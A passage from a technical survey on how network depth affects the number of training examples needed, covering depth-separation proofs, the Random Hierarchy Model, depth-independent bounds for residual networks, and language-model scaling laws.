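Neither result shows that a deep network can learn such a function. Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, point out that a compact representation doesn't explain why a feasible number of examples should be enough to find it. In the tent example, a network with 21 layers of two units has a VC dimension far below a million, so a moderate sample would be enough if training could always find the best weights. But an error of a millionth in the first tent is enough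 to scramble the final outputs, so gradient descent is unlikely to get all the weights right.

The theorems don't show that shallow networks need more data either, because a network with small weights can generalize at any width.

### Fitting the sample and missing the target

*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) compares how many examples two-layer and three-layer networks need. Both networks can have any number of ReLU units. A function's weight penalty at a given depth is the smallest sum of squared weights, divided by the number of layers, with which a network of that depth can compute it. The learning method can balance low training error against a low penalty in any proportion, but it never picks a network if another has a lower penalty and fits the sample at least as well. Training with weight decay is one such method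 if it finds the best solution.

Each input in the task is a pair of unit vectors with d entries each. The target function takes their dot product, multiplies it by √d and passes the result through a sawtooth wave that goes up and down 3d times between −1 and 1.

With three layers (L = 3), a sample size of order d¹⁵/ε² is enough for an average squared error of ε. With two layers (L = 2), the error stays above 0.0001 unless the sample grows exponentially with d, even if someone who knows the true errors chooses the trade-off between fit and regularization. An error of 0.0001 is small for outputs between −1 and 1.

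The proof for two layers has three steps:

1. No cheap two-layer network comes close to the target. A random selection of a two-layer network's units, suitably rescaled, gives nearly the same outputs as the whole network, and the lower the cost, the fewer units it takes. (Bartlett's 1996 proof replaced large sums with small ones in the same way.) Amit Daniely had shown in 2017 that two-layer networks with few units can't approximate functions of this kind, so any good approximation must have a cost that grows exponentially with d.
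2. Some cheap two-layer network fits the sample perfectly. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart, so the network can match their labels without large weights. With probability at least 1/2, its cost is at most about 45·m^((d+3)/(d−1)), which for large d is nearly proportional to m.
3. The learner never picks anything more expensive than this perfect fit. Unless m is exponentially large, its choice is therefore too cheap to be close to the target.

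With three layers, the first hidden layer can approximate the sum of products and the second can produce the sawtooth, at a cost of order d^(5/2). The network the learner chooses then has a similarly low cost. The 2015 bound by Neyshabur and colleagues limits the gap to the cube of this cost, d^7.5, divided by √m. Solving for m squares d^7.5, which gives the d¹⁵ in the sample size. For d = 10, this factor is 10¹⁵. Parkinson and colleagues conjecture that far fewer examples would suffice.

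They also proved that no function needs only polynomially many examples with two layers but exponentially many with three. If a two-layer learner succeeds, some low-norm two-layer network must be close to the target. Adding a layer that passes its input on unchanged makes it a low-norm three-layer network, so the 2015 bound applies. But the number of examples that guarantees success with three layers grows roughly as the sixth power of the number needed with two. If two layers need 1,000 examples, the theorem guarantees success with three only at around 10¹⁸, so a third layer could still greatly increase the amount of data needed.

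The sawtooth gets steeper as d grows, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that such functions may not resemble many practical predictors. They also assume that training finds the best trade-off between fit and cost, regardless of how it gets there.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2024), Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues studied networks trained in the ordinary way on a family of artificial tasks they call the Random Hierarchy Model.

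The model has a nested structure, like a picture that contains a face, which contains eyes and a mouth, which contain edges. It starts with one of c classes and replaces it with a sequence of s high-level features. It then replaces each feature with a sequence of s lower-level features, and so on for h levels, so the final input has s^h symbols. At each step, there are r equivalent sequences, called synonyms. With s = 2, for example, a feature might turn into either the pair BC or the pair CA. The rules are random but stay the same for the whole task, and no sequence can come from two different features. The network receives only the final symbols and the class.

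With c = r = 8, s = 2 and h = 3, each input has eight symbols. Generating an input means choosing one of eight classes, then choosing one of eight synonyms seven times (once at the top level, twice in the middle and four times at the bottom). There are therefore 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

Convolutional networks with L = h + 1 layers, whose filters each covered s symbols, learned the task from about

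c · r^h

examples, or 4,096 in this case. Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The formula fitted their results as they varied the number of classes, synonyms and levels, and the number of different symbols had no separate effect.

Fully connected networks with L = 2 did much worse. To bring the error down to just 70% of that from guessing, they needed a fixed share of all the possible inputs. The table shows how quickly the two quantities separate when c = r = 8 and s = 2:

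| Levels (h) | Symbols per input | Examples for a deep network, c·r^h | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 32 | 262,144 | 8 × 10²⁸ |

The experiments tested two-layer networks only at h = 2, so the comparison at three levels is an extrapolation. If a two-layer network needed even 1% of the possible inputs at three levels, it would need 168,000 examples, 41 times as many as the deep network.

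A task with more levels still needs more data, because each level multiplies the amount needed by r. This growth is moderate relative to the input length. Here each level doubles the length and multiplies the data needed by eight, so the data needed grow as the cube of the length.

Unlike adding levels to the task, adding layers to a network that was already deep enough for the task made little difference to the number of examples it needed. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained deep fully connected networks, whose design does not reflect how the symbols group together. These needed about s^h times as much data as the convolutional networks, which is 8 times as much at three levels. But networks with six layers had almost the same test error as those with only as many layers as the task had levels.

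### Finding synonyms by counting

Replacing one synonym with another never changes the class, so synonyms in the same position occur equally often with each class. Sequences that aren't synonyms usually have different frequencies. A learner can therefore find the synonyms by counting, if it has enough examples to tell real differences from chance.

With c = r = 8, eight different symbols, s = 2 and h = 3, the calculation goes as follows:

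1. For a given class, three choices among eight synonyms, one at each level, determine which pair of symbols appears in a given position. These 512 routes lead to 64 possible pairs, or eight routes per pair on average.
2. Since the rules are random, the number of routes varies from pair to pair by about √8, which is 35% of the average. This variation is the signal that distinguishes one group of synonyms from another.
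3. There are 8 × 64 = 512 combinations of a class and a pair, so in a sample of m examples each combination occurs about m/512 times. Chance makes this count vary by about its square root.
4. With 512 examples, each combination occurs about once, and the noise is as large as the count itself. With 4,096, each occurs about eight times, and the noise is down to 35%, the same size as the signal.

In general, the signal equals the noise when m = c·r^h, which matches the number of examples the deep networks needed. Adding a level makes the signal weaker because one more random choice separates the symbols from the class.

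Once a learner has grouped the synonyms, it can replace each pair with a single symbol. This halves the length of the input, and the same procedure works at the next level. The signal is stronger there because fewer choices remain, so the lowest level determines how much data the whole task needs.

To see whether trained networks do something similar, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's output changed. At about c·r^h examples, the second and later layers stopped responding to swaps at the lowest level. The networks learned all the levels at about the same sample size. At this sample size, a simplified two-layer network that looks at one pair of symbols needed only one step of gradient descent to group the synonyms.

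Two further experiments show that depth alone isn't enough. One trained deep networks in the "lazy" regime, where a very wide network's weights barely change and the network behaves like kernel regression. These networks had the right architecture for a two-level task, but their error stayed well above zero even when the training set contained nearly all the possible inputs.

In the other experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class, so counting pairs could not distinguish the classes. Ordinary deep networks then did little better than guessing, particularly with more than two symbols, even after training on over 90% of the possible inputs. The simplest such task is to determine whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. This task, called parity, is known to be very hard to learn with gradient-based training.

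The networks also use more data than the task requires. A method that trains one layer at a time and explicitly clusters the results needs only about √c·r^h examples, or 1,448 in the three-level case. In principle, a learner could do far better on tasks with many levels. With eight symbols, eight classes and eight synonyms, the rules for one level contain about 120 nats of information. By Jeon and Van Roy's argument, an ideal learner would reach an average error of 0.1 nats after about 3,600 examples at three levels and 6,000 at five, where a deep network needs 262,144. The information in the rules grows linearly with the number of levels, while the number of examples needed to detect faint correlations grows exponentially. But even at three levels, the ideal learner would have to weigh about 10¹⁵⁶ possible sets of rules.

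### Proofs for deep and shallow networks

The formula c·r^h came from experiments and an approximate calculation. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn these tasks from about r^h examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly. Their network has one trained layer per level, and gradient descent trains the layers one at a time, starting at the bottom:

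1. The lowest layer learns to predict the class from the first group of s symbols alone. Its output for each group approximates the probability of every class given that group. Synonyms therefore get nearly the same output.
2. A fixed set of random sines and cosines transforms these outputs. Outputs that were nearly equal stay close together, while clearly different ones become almost perpendicular, as if they were distinct new symbols.
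3. The next layer learns to predict the class from the first group of these new symbols, and so on up to the top.

Training each layer is a regression problem with a single minimum, which gradient descent can find. The random sines and cosines remove most of the error from the layer below, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. Learning a group of symbols l levels below the class takes a number of examples proportional to r^l, so the lowest level accounts for most of the data needed, as in the counting argument.

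The proof assumes that the learner knows s, that no possible group of symbols is too rare, and that groups that aren't synonyms have sufficiently different class probabilities. Ren and colleagues showed that random rules meet these conditions with high probability in one range of sizes, if every symbol is equally likely to come first in a group. The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows, and is of little use for small tasks. In the three-level example, its extra factors raise that number from 512 to about 12.6 million, even without constants and logarithms, when there are only 16.8 million possible inputs.

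The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples is still a conjecture, based on the two-level experiments and a heuristic argument. A proof would have to show that no two-layer network can use the hierarchy in some other way.

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) proved both halves for a different family of tasks in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*. Each input consists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The target function multiplies the numbers in pairs, then multiplies those products in pairs, and so on up to the product of all d numbers. It then adds up the products from every level, with a suitable weight for each level. With eight numbers, there are four products of two, two products of four and one product of eight.

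No network with a fixed number of layers can approximate this target well once d is large enough, provided that its width is at most polynomial in d, its nonlinearities are smooth and its spectral norms aren't too large. Each smooth unit behaves almost like a low-degree polynomial, so with a fixed number of layers the degree of the whole network stays far below √d. But products of at least √d inputs make up a third or more of the target. The network can't fit these products, however much data it has, so its root-mean-square error is at least a quarter of the target's typical size.

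A network with about log₂ d layers can learn the target one layer at a time, because each layer only has to multiply pairs of products that the previous layer computed. The sums of shorter products indicate which pairs are worth combining, much as correlations with the class do in the Random Hierarchy Model.

The sample size in the theorem is polynomial but very large, roughly d¹⁰ per layer for this target, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner also uses units that multiply their inputs and sets one weight at a time, although Ren, Wang and Lee show how to convert the trained network into a more standard one with two extra layers. The lower bound doesn't cover ReLUs, which aren't smooth.

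Tabanelli and colleagues give much smaller sample sizes for a simpler task, but one step of their argument is still a conjecture. Each input is d random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The target computes a small number of quadratic features from them and then a quadratic function of those features, so it has degree four. Kernel methods, which can't adapt their features to the task, need on the order of d⁴ examples. A method that first finds the features and then combines them should need only about d² times the number of features. With d = 100 and ten features, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million. Experiments with d between 80 and 140 agreed with the smaller prediction. The comparison doesn't rule out that a two-layer network that learns its features could do as well.

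### Sentences with no fixed structure

In the original Random Hierarchy Model, every feature has the same number of parts, so the grouping of symbols is fixed in advance. Real sentences don't have such a fixed layout. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) let each feature split into either two or three parts, so a sentence with three levels can have from 8 to 27 symbols. The same three symbols might be one group of three, or a group of two followed by the start of the next group.

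Their formula for the number of examples a deep network needs is, apart from constants,

v · r₃ · (2r₂/p²)^(h−1),

where v is the number of symbols and also of classes, r₂ and r₃ are the numbers of two-part and three-part synonyms for each feature, and p is the chance that a feature has two parts. With 16 symbols, r₂ = 4, r₃ = 64 and p = 1/2, the formula gives about 33,000 examples for two levels and a million for three. Part of the increase from each level comes from the uncertain grouping, because a useful correlation now appears in only some of the sentences.

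Parley and colleagues derived the formula from an algorithm that infers the rules by counting, starting with the lowest level. They proved that the algorithm recovers the rules if the vocabulary is large and the statistics are exact, and calculated how many sentences it takes to estimate those statistics. They conjectured that trained networks need the same number, and tested this with two kinds of convolutional network and with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. As they increased the number of symbols, the amount of data all three needed grew as predicted. At three levels, a convolutional network designed around groups of two and three needed far fewer examples than the transformer, and the ordinary convolutional network was in between. When many sentences could belong to more than one class, the convolutional networks approached the lowest error any method could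 achieve.

These sentences are still simpler than real ones, because every symbol lies the same number of levels below the class. In English, a single word and a long clause can fill the same place in a sentence, and a clause can contain another clause.

### How closely real data resemble these tasks

The Random Hierarchy Model lacks several properties that theorists often use to explain why real data are learnable. With some settings it generates every possible sequence of symbols, so the inputs don't lie on a simple surface within a larger space. Changing one symbol can change the class, and the class depends on all the symbols. Deep networks still learn the task, so hierarchical structure can make data learnable without these properties, as long as the parts correlate with the class.

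There is some evidence that natural data are built up from parts in this way. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, used the same type of model to study diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise. The theory predicts an abrupt change at a certain point in this process, and experiments on images and language confirmed it. However, the experiments didn't measure how many examples a classifier needs at each depth.

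Cagnetta and colleagues also applied their formula to CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, it gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which they consider comparable to what modern networks need. But they assumed plausible numbers of levels and synonyms rather than measuring them. With four levels and 15 synonyms, the formula would give about 500,000 examples, ten times the size of the training set.

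Real images also contain noise, and some features are much more common than others. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest adding both to the model, and expect that uneven frequencies could lead to several characteristic sample sizes instead of one.

The model also doesn't explain all the benefits of depth on real images. If CIFAR-10 has about three levels of structure, four layers should be enough and more should make little difference, but the residual networks that He and colleagues trained on it kept improving from 20 layers to 110. Real networks may need many layers to process each level of structure in a photograph, or the extra layers may help for reasons unrelated to hierarchy.

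## Conditions under which extra layers add no cost, 2019 to 2026

Most sample complexity guarantees get worse with depth because each new layer can stretch or rearrange the output of the layers below it. Since 2019, theorists have found conditions under which the guarantees don't get worse as layers are added. Some conditions limit how much a layer can change its input, and others limit how many different functions the layers can produce together.

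In this section, L is the number of steps a network repeats between its first and last layers. Each step contains one or two layers of weights, so the network's depth in the usual sense is at most about 2L.

### Corrections of size 1/L

A residual network adds a correction to its input at each step. Suppose the correction can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most a. The whole step can then stretch it by at most 1 + a, and L steps by at most (1 + a)^L. If the network divides each correction by L, the limit becomes (1 + a/L)^L, which stays below e^a at any depth. For a = 1:

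| Steps (L) | Full-size corrections, (1 + a)^L | Corrections divided by L, (1 + a/L)^L |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2.69 |
| 152 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ | 2.71 |

Multiplying out the second product shows why it stays small. Each term corresponds to a route through the network that passes through some of the corrections and takes the shortcut around the rest. At most L^p/p! routes pass through exactly p corrections, and each has weight (a/L)^p, so together they contribute at most a^p/p!, however many steps the network has. With a = 1 and 152 steps, routes through five or more corrections make up less than 0.4% of the total.

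The residual networks that won the ImageNet contest in 2015 had no factor of 1/L, so these results don't directly apply to them.

### A charge for every ReLU

E, Ma and Wang (2019), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks*, used these routes to measure the size of a network. Their weighted path norm multiplies the magnitudes of the weights along each route from an input to the output, multiplies the result by 3 for every ReLU on the way, and adds up all the routes. If this norm is at most Q and the n inputs lie between 0 and 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most

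3Q · √(2·ln(2n)/m).

Neither depth nor width appears.

The proof resembles peeling but works upward one step at a time. The sum entering a ReLU combines the original inputs with the outputs of earlier ReLUs. The earlier ReLUs contribute the same factor of 2 as in peeling, and the original inputs add 1, for a total of 3. Since the norm includes a factor of 3 for each ReLU, the bound keeps the same form at each step.

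In a plain network, every route passes through a ReLU at every layer, so the norm contains a factor of 3^L, which grows exponentially with depth. In a residual network, a route picks up a factor of 3 only where it doesn't take the shortcut. Suppose the routes through each correction have a total weight of at most a/L at every unit, and the first and last layers have size 1. The norm is then at most (1 + 3a/L)^L, which is below e^(3a). With a = 1 and L = 152, the bound is about 20. Without the division by L, it would be 4¹⁵², or about 3 × 10⁹¹.

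A norm of 20 still doesn't give a useful guarantee for a small dataset. With 3,072 inputs, as in CIFAR-10, the explicit bound requires about 120 million examples for a gap of 0.1 in a squared error that runs from 0 to 1. But that many examples are enough for any number of steps.

E and colleagues also bound the approximation error. They consider the network that minimizes the training error plus a penalty proportional to the weighted path norm. With corrections of width h, its expected squared error on new data is at most

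16K²/(L·h) + a term of order (K + 1)·√(ln n/m).

K is the Barron norm, which measures how large the weights must be to write the target as a two-layer ReLU network of unlimited width. Extra steps reduce the first term and do not change the second.

However, the guarantee depends only on the product of the number of steps L and the width h, so 100 steps of width 10 have the same one as 10 steps of width 100. The proof splits the L·h units of a two-layer network into L groups and stacks the groups. Shortcuts carry the input to each group and the running total to the output, so no route passes through more than one ReLU. Extra steps therefore require no more data here, but they have no advantage over extra width.

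### Gradient descent from random weights

The result by E and colleagues assumes that training finds the best network under their penalty. *Algorithm-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Deep Residual Networks* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2019) analyzes ordinary gradient descent with no penalty, again with corrections of size 1/L. To reach an error rate of ε, training needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples, times a factor that depends on the margin and at most logarithmically on depth. An earlier theorem for plain networks, by two of the same authors, requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth.

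In the proof, the weights stay so close to their random starting values that the output is almost linear in the weights. The output's sensitivity to the weights of any one middle layer is proportional to 1/L, where L is the network's depth, so the total contribution of the middle layers stays below a fixed limit regardless of depth.

The theorem applies only to extremely wide networks, with width at least of order 1/ε¹⁴ for an error rate of ε. For a 10% error rate, that is 10¹⁴ units, before other factors are included. The theorem also assumes that an infinitely wide two-layer network with random hidden weights could classify every input with a margin. So, as with the result by E and colleagues, the task doesn't require a deep network.

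### Layers as moments in time

Another line of work treats the layers as steps in time. If each of L layers adds a correction scaled by T/L, then increasing L divides the same total time T into smaller steps. As L goes to infinity, the signal follows a differential equation. A single generalization bound that holds for the equation and for all the networks approaching it can't grow without limit as layers are added.

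*On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (Huang, Sun and Wu, 2026) describes a guarantee of this kind that Marion published in 2023. It requires the weights to change smoothly from one layer to the next, by an amount proportional to 1/L in a network of L layers. Neighboring layers are then almost copies of each other, so adding more of them lets the network represent few new functions. With m training examples, the bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks only as m^(−1/4), as in the depth-independent bound by Golowich and colleagues.

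Huang and colleagues improved the rate to 1/√m. For networks with a finite number of steps they also dropped the smoothness condition, though the differential equation still needs a weaker version of it. They make four assumptions:

- The inputs and labels are bounded.
- The magnitudes of the weights entering each unit add up to at most A, which is the same kind of limit that Bartlett used in 1996. The added constants are also at most A.
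- The nonlinearity belongs to a family that includes the ReLU and tanh, a common S-shaped function.
- A small change in the output causes only a small change in the loss.

Let s be the steepest slope of the nonlinearity. At each step, the Rademacher complexity grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2sA²T/L, plus an amount proportional to T/(L√m). Over L steps, the factors multiply to less than e^(2sA²T), and the added amounts sum to an amount proportional to T/√m. The leading term therefore does not depend on L. A second term does, but it can only lower the bound, and it is zero for the ReLU.

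The leading term can still be enormous. With s = A = 1 and T = 6, the exponential is about 163,000, and the number of examples grows as its square, about 26 billion. Raising A to 15, the earlier figure for a unit with 333 inputs, makes the exponential about 10¹¹⁷². In an ordinary residual network, each correction has full size, so T = L and the bound again grows exponentially with depth.

### Measurements on SVHN and CIFAR

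Huang and colleagues also trained residual networks of this kind on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories). Each network had four blocks of L steps. L was 3, 6, 12 or 24 when T = 6, and 4, 8, 16 or 32 when T = 8. The gap between test loss and training loss didn't grow with L, and the curves for the two largest values of L mostly overlapped. As the number of training images, m, increased, the gap shrank roughly as 1/√m.

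They also measured test accuracy at several sample sizes. These are the results for T = 6, with 6 and 24 steps per block:

| Training images | SVHN, 6 steps | SVHN, 24 steps | CIFAR-10, 6 steps | CIFAR-10, 24 steps | CIFAR-100, 6 steps | CIFAR-100, 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 49.2% | 53.4% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 90.9% | 91.5% | 66.2% | 69.6% |
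| 40,000 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 68.1% | 72.6% |
| 50,000 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 92.8% | 93.6% | 72.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the deeper network trained on 40,000 images matched the accuracy of the shallower one trained on 50,000. On SVHN, depth made almost no difference.

These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the smaller corrections are the reason. At a fixed T, every deeper network also had smaller corrections, and the experiments didn't include deeper networks whose corrections stayed the same size. Residual networks with full-size corrections can also improve up to about 1,000 layers with suitable training, as they did on CIFAR-10 in 2016.

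### Counting the functions that layers can produce

*Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow* (Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026), first posted in May 2025, gives a more general account. The September 2026 version comes with proofs of all its statements in Lean, a computer proof checker.

They fix a set of allowed layers and change only the number of layers. A network with up to L layers can combine members of the set in any order and use them more than once. Let N(ε) be the number of resulting functions that differ by more than about ε on the training inputs. The part of the error bound that depends on depth is then proportional to

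(1/√m) · ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε,

where the integral runs over all levels of resolution ε. The constant in front depends on the output layer but not on L. If the output layer preserves the differences between these functions, the same count also gives a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity. An extra layer therefore adds to this cost only if it creates functions that differ noticeably from the existing ones on the sample.

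The temperature example is a simple case. If the tent is the only allowed layer, networks with up to L layers can produce only L + 1 functions. The logarithm of L + 1 grows very slowly, so 20 more levels of structure took only 34 more readings.

Sonoda and colleagues compare three sets of two layers each, all built from ReLUs and all mapping the interval from 0 to 1 into itself:

- **Contracting:** One layer computes x/4 and the other (x + 3)/4. Each brings any two inputs four times closer together.
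- **Commuting:** One layer adds 0.1 and the other about 0.07, and both cut off the result at 1. The order of the layers makes no difference.
- **Expanding:** Each layer stretches a small part of the interval over the whole of it and sends everything outside a slightly larger part to a constant. The steepest slope is 20.

They counted the functions that differ by more than 0.01 somewhere on the interval:

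| Layers, at most | Contracting | Commuting | Expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 31 | 15 | 31 |
| 6 | 31 | 28 | 127 |
| 9 | 31 | 49 | 1,023 |

After five contracting layers, the output is within 0.001 of a constant for every input, so further layers produce no new functions at this resolution. With commuting layers, only the number of times each layer appears matters, so the number of distinct functions grows roughly as the square of the depth L, and its logarithm as log L, until the shifts fill the available range. With expanding layers, the number of distinct functions doubles with each layer, so its logarithm grows in proportion to L.

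The number of examples required is roughly proportional to this logarithm. At nine layers, the logarithm is 3.4 for the contracting set and 6.9 for the expanding set, so the expanding set needs about twice as much data. At 100 layers, the logarithms are 3.4 and 70, so the expanding set needs about 20 times as much.

Layers with adjustable weights can require more training data. If a network has L layers, each with p weights, and each layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to Λ > 1 while signals stay within a bounded range, the early weights need extra precision. This adds only about L·ln Λ per weight to the logarithm of the covering number, or on the order of p·L²·ln Λ across all pL weights. The VC bound for ReLU networks with p weights per layer grows with depth in the same way. Norm-product bounds contain Λ^L rather than its logarithm because they allow signals to grow without limit.

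### What the sample reveals

A set of layers can produce many functions that are indistinguishable on a particular sample. With the expanding layers above, the number of distinguishable functions keeps doubling only if some test points fall in narrow intervals, about 3 × 10⁻⁷ wide at nine layers. On 4,001 evenly spaced points, the number stops rising after about five layers.

Sonoda and colleagues found the same effect in a simplified model of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Each layer is one step of a program that processes a string of symbols. If the next symbol matches the one specified for that step, the step removes it. Otherwise, it replaces the whole string with copies of a single symbol.

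With three symbols, there are 88,573 programs of up to ten steps. When outputs were compared by their first three symbols, these programs produced only 1,184 different sets of results on a sample of 200 random strings. Most long programs fail on every string in the sample, so they can't be distinguished there from one of three constant functions. The logarithm of the number of programs grows in proportion to L, but the logarithm of the number distinguishable on the sample grows only as log L.

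### The best depth for a given sample

Extra layers usually reduce the approximation error, while the estimation error stays level or rises. At the depth where the two errors are equal, their sum is at most twice its minimum. Sonoda and colleagues use this to calculate a suitable depth for a sample of m examples, leaving out constants.

Suppose the target is the result of a repeated calculation that gets 25% closer to the answer at each step. The approximation error is then (3/4)^L. If the layers are contracting, the estimation error is about 1/√m at any depth, and the two errors are equal at

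L = ln m / (2·ln(4/3)).

In a less favorable case, the approximation error falls only as L^(−2), as in some numerical methods that divide a calculation into L steps. The estimation error rises as √(L/m), as with expanding layers like those in the one-dimensional example. The two errors are equal at L = m^(1/5).

| | m = 1,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Level estimation error: balancing depth | 12 | 24 |
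| Sum of errors at that depth | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Sum of errors at 100 layers | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Rising estimation error: balancing depth | 4 | 16 |
| Sum of errors at that depth | 0.126 | 0.008 |
| Sum of errors at 100 layers | 0.316 | 0.010 |

When the estimation error does not grow with depth, 12 layers are enough for a thousand examples, and more layers do no harm. When the layers commute, the estimation error grows as √(log L/m), and the balancing depths are slightly lower, at about 10 or 11 layers and 22 layers.

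When the estimation error rises with depth, too many layers make the bound worse. With a thousand examples, the bound is 2.5 times as high at 100 layers as at four, but with a million examples, it is only slightly higher at 100 layers than at 16. Doubling the depth at which the two errors balance takes 32 times as much data. That depth is only a rough guide to the best one, since the sum of the errors is lowest at about 7 layers for a thousand examples and 28 for a million.

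These depths come from comparing a network with shallower ones that have the same width and kind of layer. The comparison doesn't show whether a wide, shallow network with the same number of weights would need less data. In a fully connected layer, the number of weights p grows as the square of the width, and Sonoda and colleagues don't solve the problem of choosing depth and width together.

### Depth that grows with log m

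The suitable depth also grows with log m in Schmidt-Hieber's *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (2020). The target is a composition of several smooth functions, each depending on only a few variables. If each function depends on t variables and has r derivatives, the average squared error falls about as fast as m^(−2r/(2r+t)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

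The total number of inputs doesn't affect this exponent. With 100 inputs, t = 2 and r = 2, halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data. For an equally smooth function of all 100 inputs with no such structure, it would take about 67 million times as much.

Depth helps here because approximating smooth functions involves multiplication, which a ReLU network can only approximate. A network that can square numbers can also multiply them, and it can compute squares by adding up repeated tents:

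x(1 − x) = t(x)/4 + t(t(x))/16 + t(t(t(x)))/64 + …,

where t is now the tent function from the temperature example. Stopping after L terms leaves an error of at most 4^(−L)/3. For this error to shrink as a power of 1/m, the number of terms, and so the number of layers, has to grow only in proportion to log m. Sonoda and colleagues also note that part of the approximation error in this setting falls exponentially with depth. But Schmidt-Hieber's theorem limits the number of nonzero weights, which ordinary training doesn't do.

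### Functions that need more stretching

The limits that let a network add layers without needing more training data also restrict what it can compute. If each of the L layers makes a correction of size a/L, and the first and last layers don't stretch distances, the slope of the whole network is at most e^a, whatever its depth. Applying the tent function k times produces a slope of 2^k. With a = 1, the network's slope can't exceed 2.72, so it can't compute the tent function applied twice, which has a slope of 4.

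To compute the tent function applied k times, a has to be at least 0.69k. The limit e^(3a) on the weighted path norm then grows as 8^k, which is about 10¹⁸ for 20 levels. Such a guarantee can therefore grow exponentially with the number of levels in the task, even though it doesn't grow with the number of layers in the network.

Ordinary training doesn't enforce these limits on stretching either. In Nagarajan and Kolter's networks, the product of the spectral norms grew with the size of the training set, so a limit that held for a small sample could fail for a larger one. Keeping signals within a bounded range is a more realistic requirement, because normalization layers can ensure it.

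## Adding layers to language models, 2020 to 2026

Developers of language models mostly choose the number of layers by experiment. They train models of different shapes and compare their loss on new text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 10%.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. Each layer has an attention step, which lets each position in the text draw on earlier ones, and a small two-layer network that processes each position separately. Each step adds a correction to its input, as in a residual network. In this section, L is the number of transformer layers, so depth as defined earlier is several times L, and m is the number of training tokens. A model of width h has about 12·L·h² weights, written W.

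### Reading each token once

According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), most language-model training makes a single pass over a large collection of web text. This almost removes the generalization gap. Each batch is new to the model, so the model's loss on it, measured before the weights change, is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new text. Memorizing the batch also helps little, because the model won't see that text again unless the collection contains duplicates.

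Extra layers are therefore unlikely to cause overfitting. They can reduce the approximation error and make training easier or harder. The amount of data still matters, because more tokens also mean more training steps. If a deep model has a high loss after one pass, it may have learned slowly or seen too little text, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

### Laws that count weights and tokens

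In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. When they held the number of weights fixed, the loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme shapes did clearly worse than predicted from their size.

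In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a law to the results of a large set of models, often called the Chinchilla models:

loss = a/W^α + b/m^β + a constant,

where α is about 0.34 and β about 0.3. For a fixed amount of computation, the law gives the best division between weights and tokens. With 100 times as much computation, a developer should use about ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. The number of layers doesn't appear, so a 10-layer model and a 100-layer model with the same number of weights get the same recommendation.

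Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using more of the computation to add weights. Later work traced most of this disagreement to the embedding weights, which turn tokens into vectors. Kaplan and colleagues left these out of their count, which matters most for small models. The smallest model listed in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues, 2024) has 5.2 million weights, but only 0.33 million by Kaplan's count.

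The recommendation also depends on which measurements go into the fit. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same kind of law to models of many shapes. For 100 times as much computation, the fit to all the measurements gave 8 times as many weights and 12 times as many tokens. The fit to only those measurements taken after 120 billion tokens of training gave 40 times as many weights and 2.5 times as many tokens.

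### Loss that falls as one over depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, replaced the term for the number of weights with separate terms for width and depth:

loss = a/h^0.98 + c/L^1.2 + b/m^0.30 + a constant.

The formula was fitted to published results for 203 Chinchilla models, excluding the 40 with the highest loss. Its average error was 0.4% of the loss. The depth exponent has a standard error of 0.3 and is consistent with 1, which would mean that doubling the number of layers halves the depth term.

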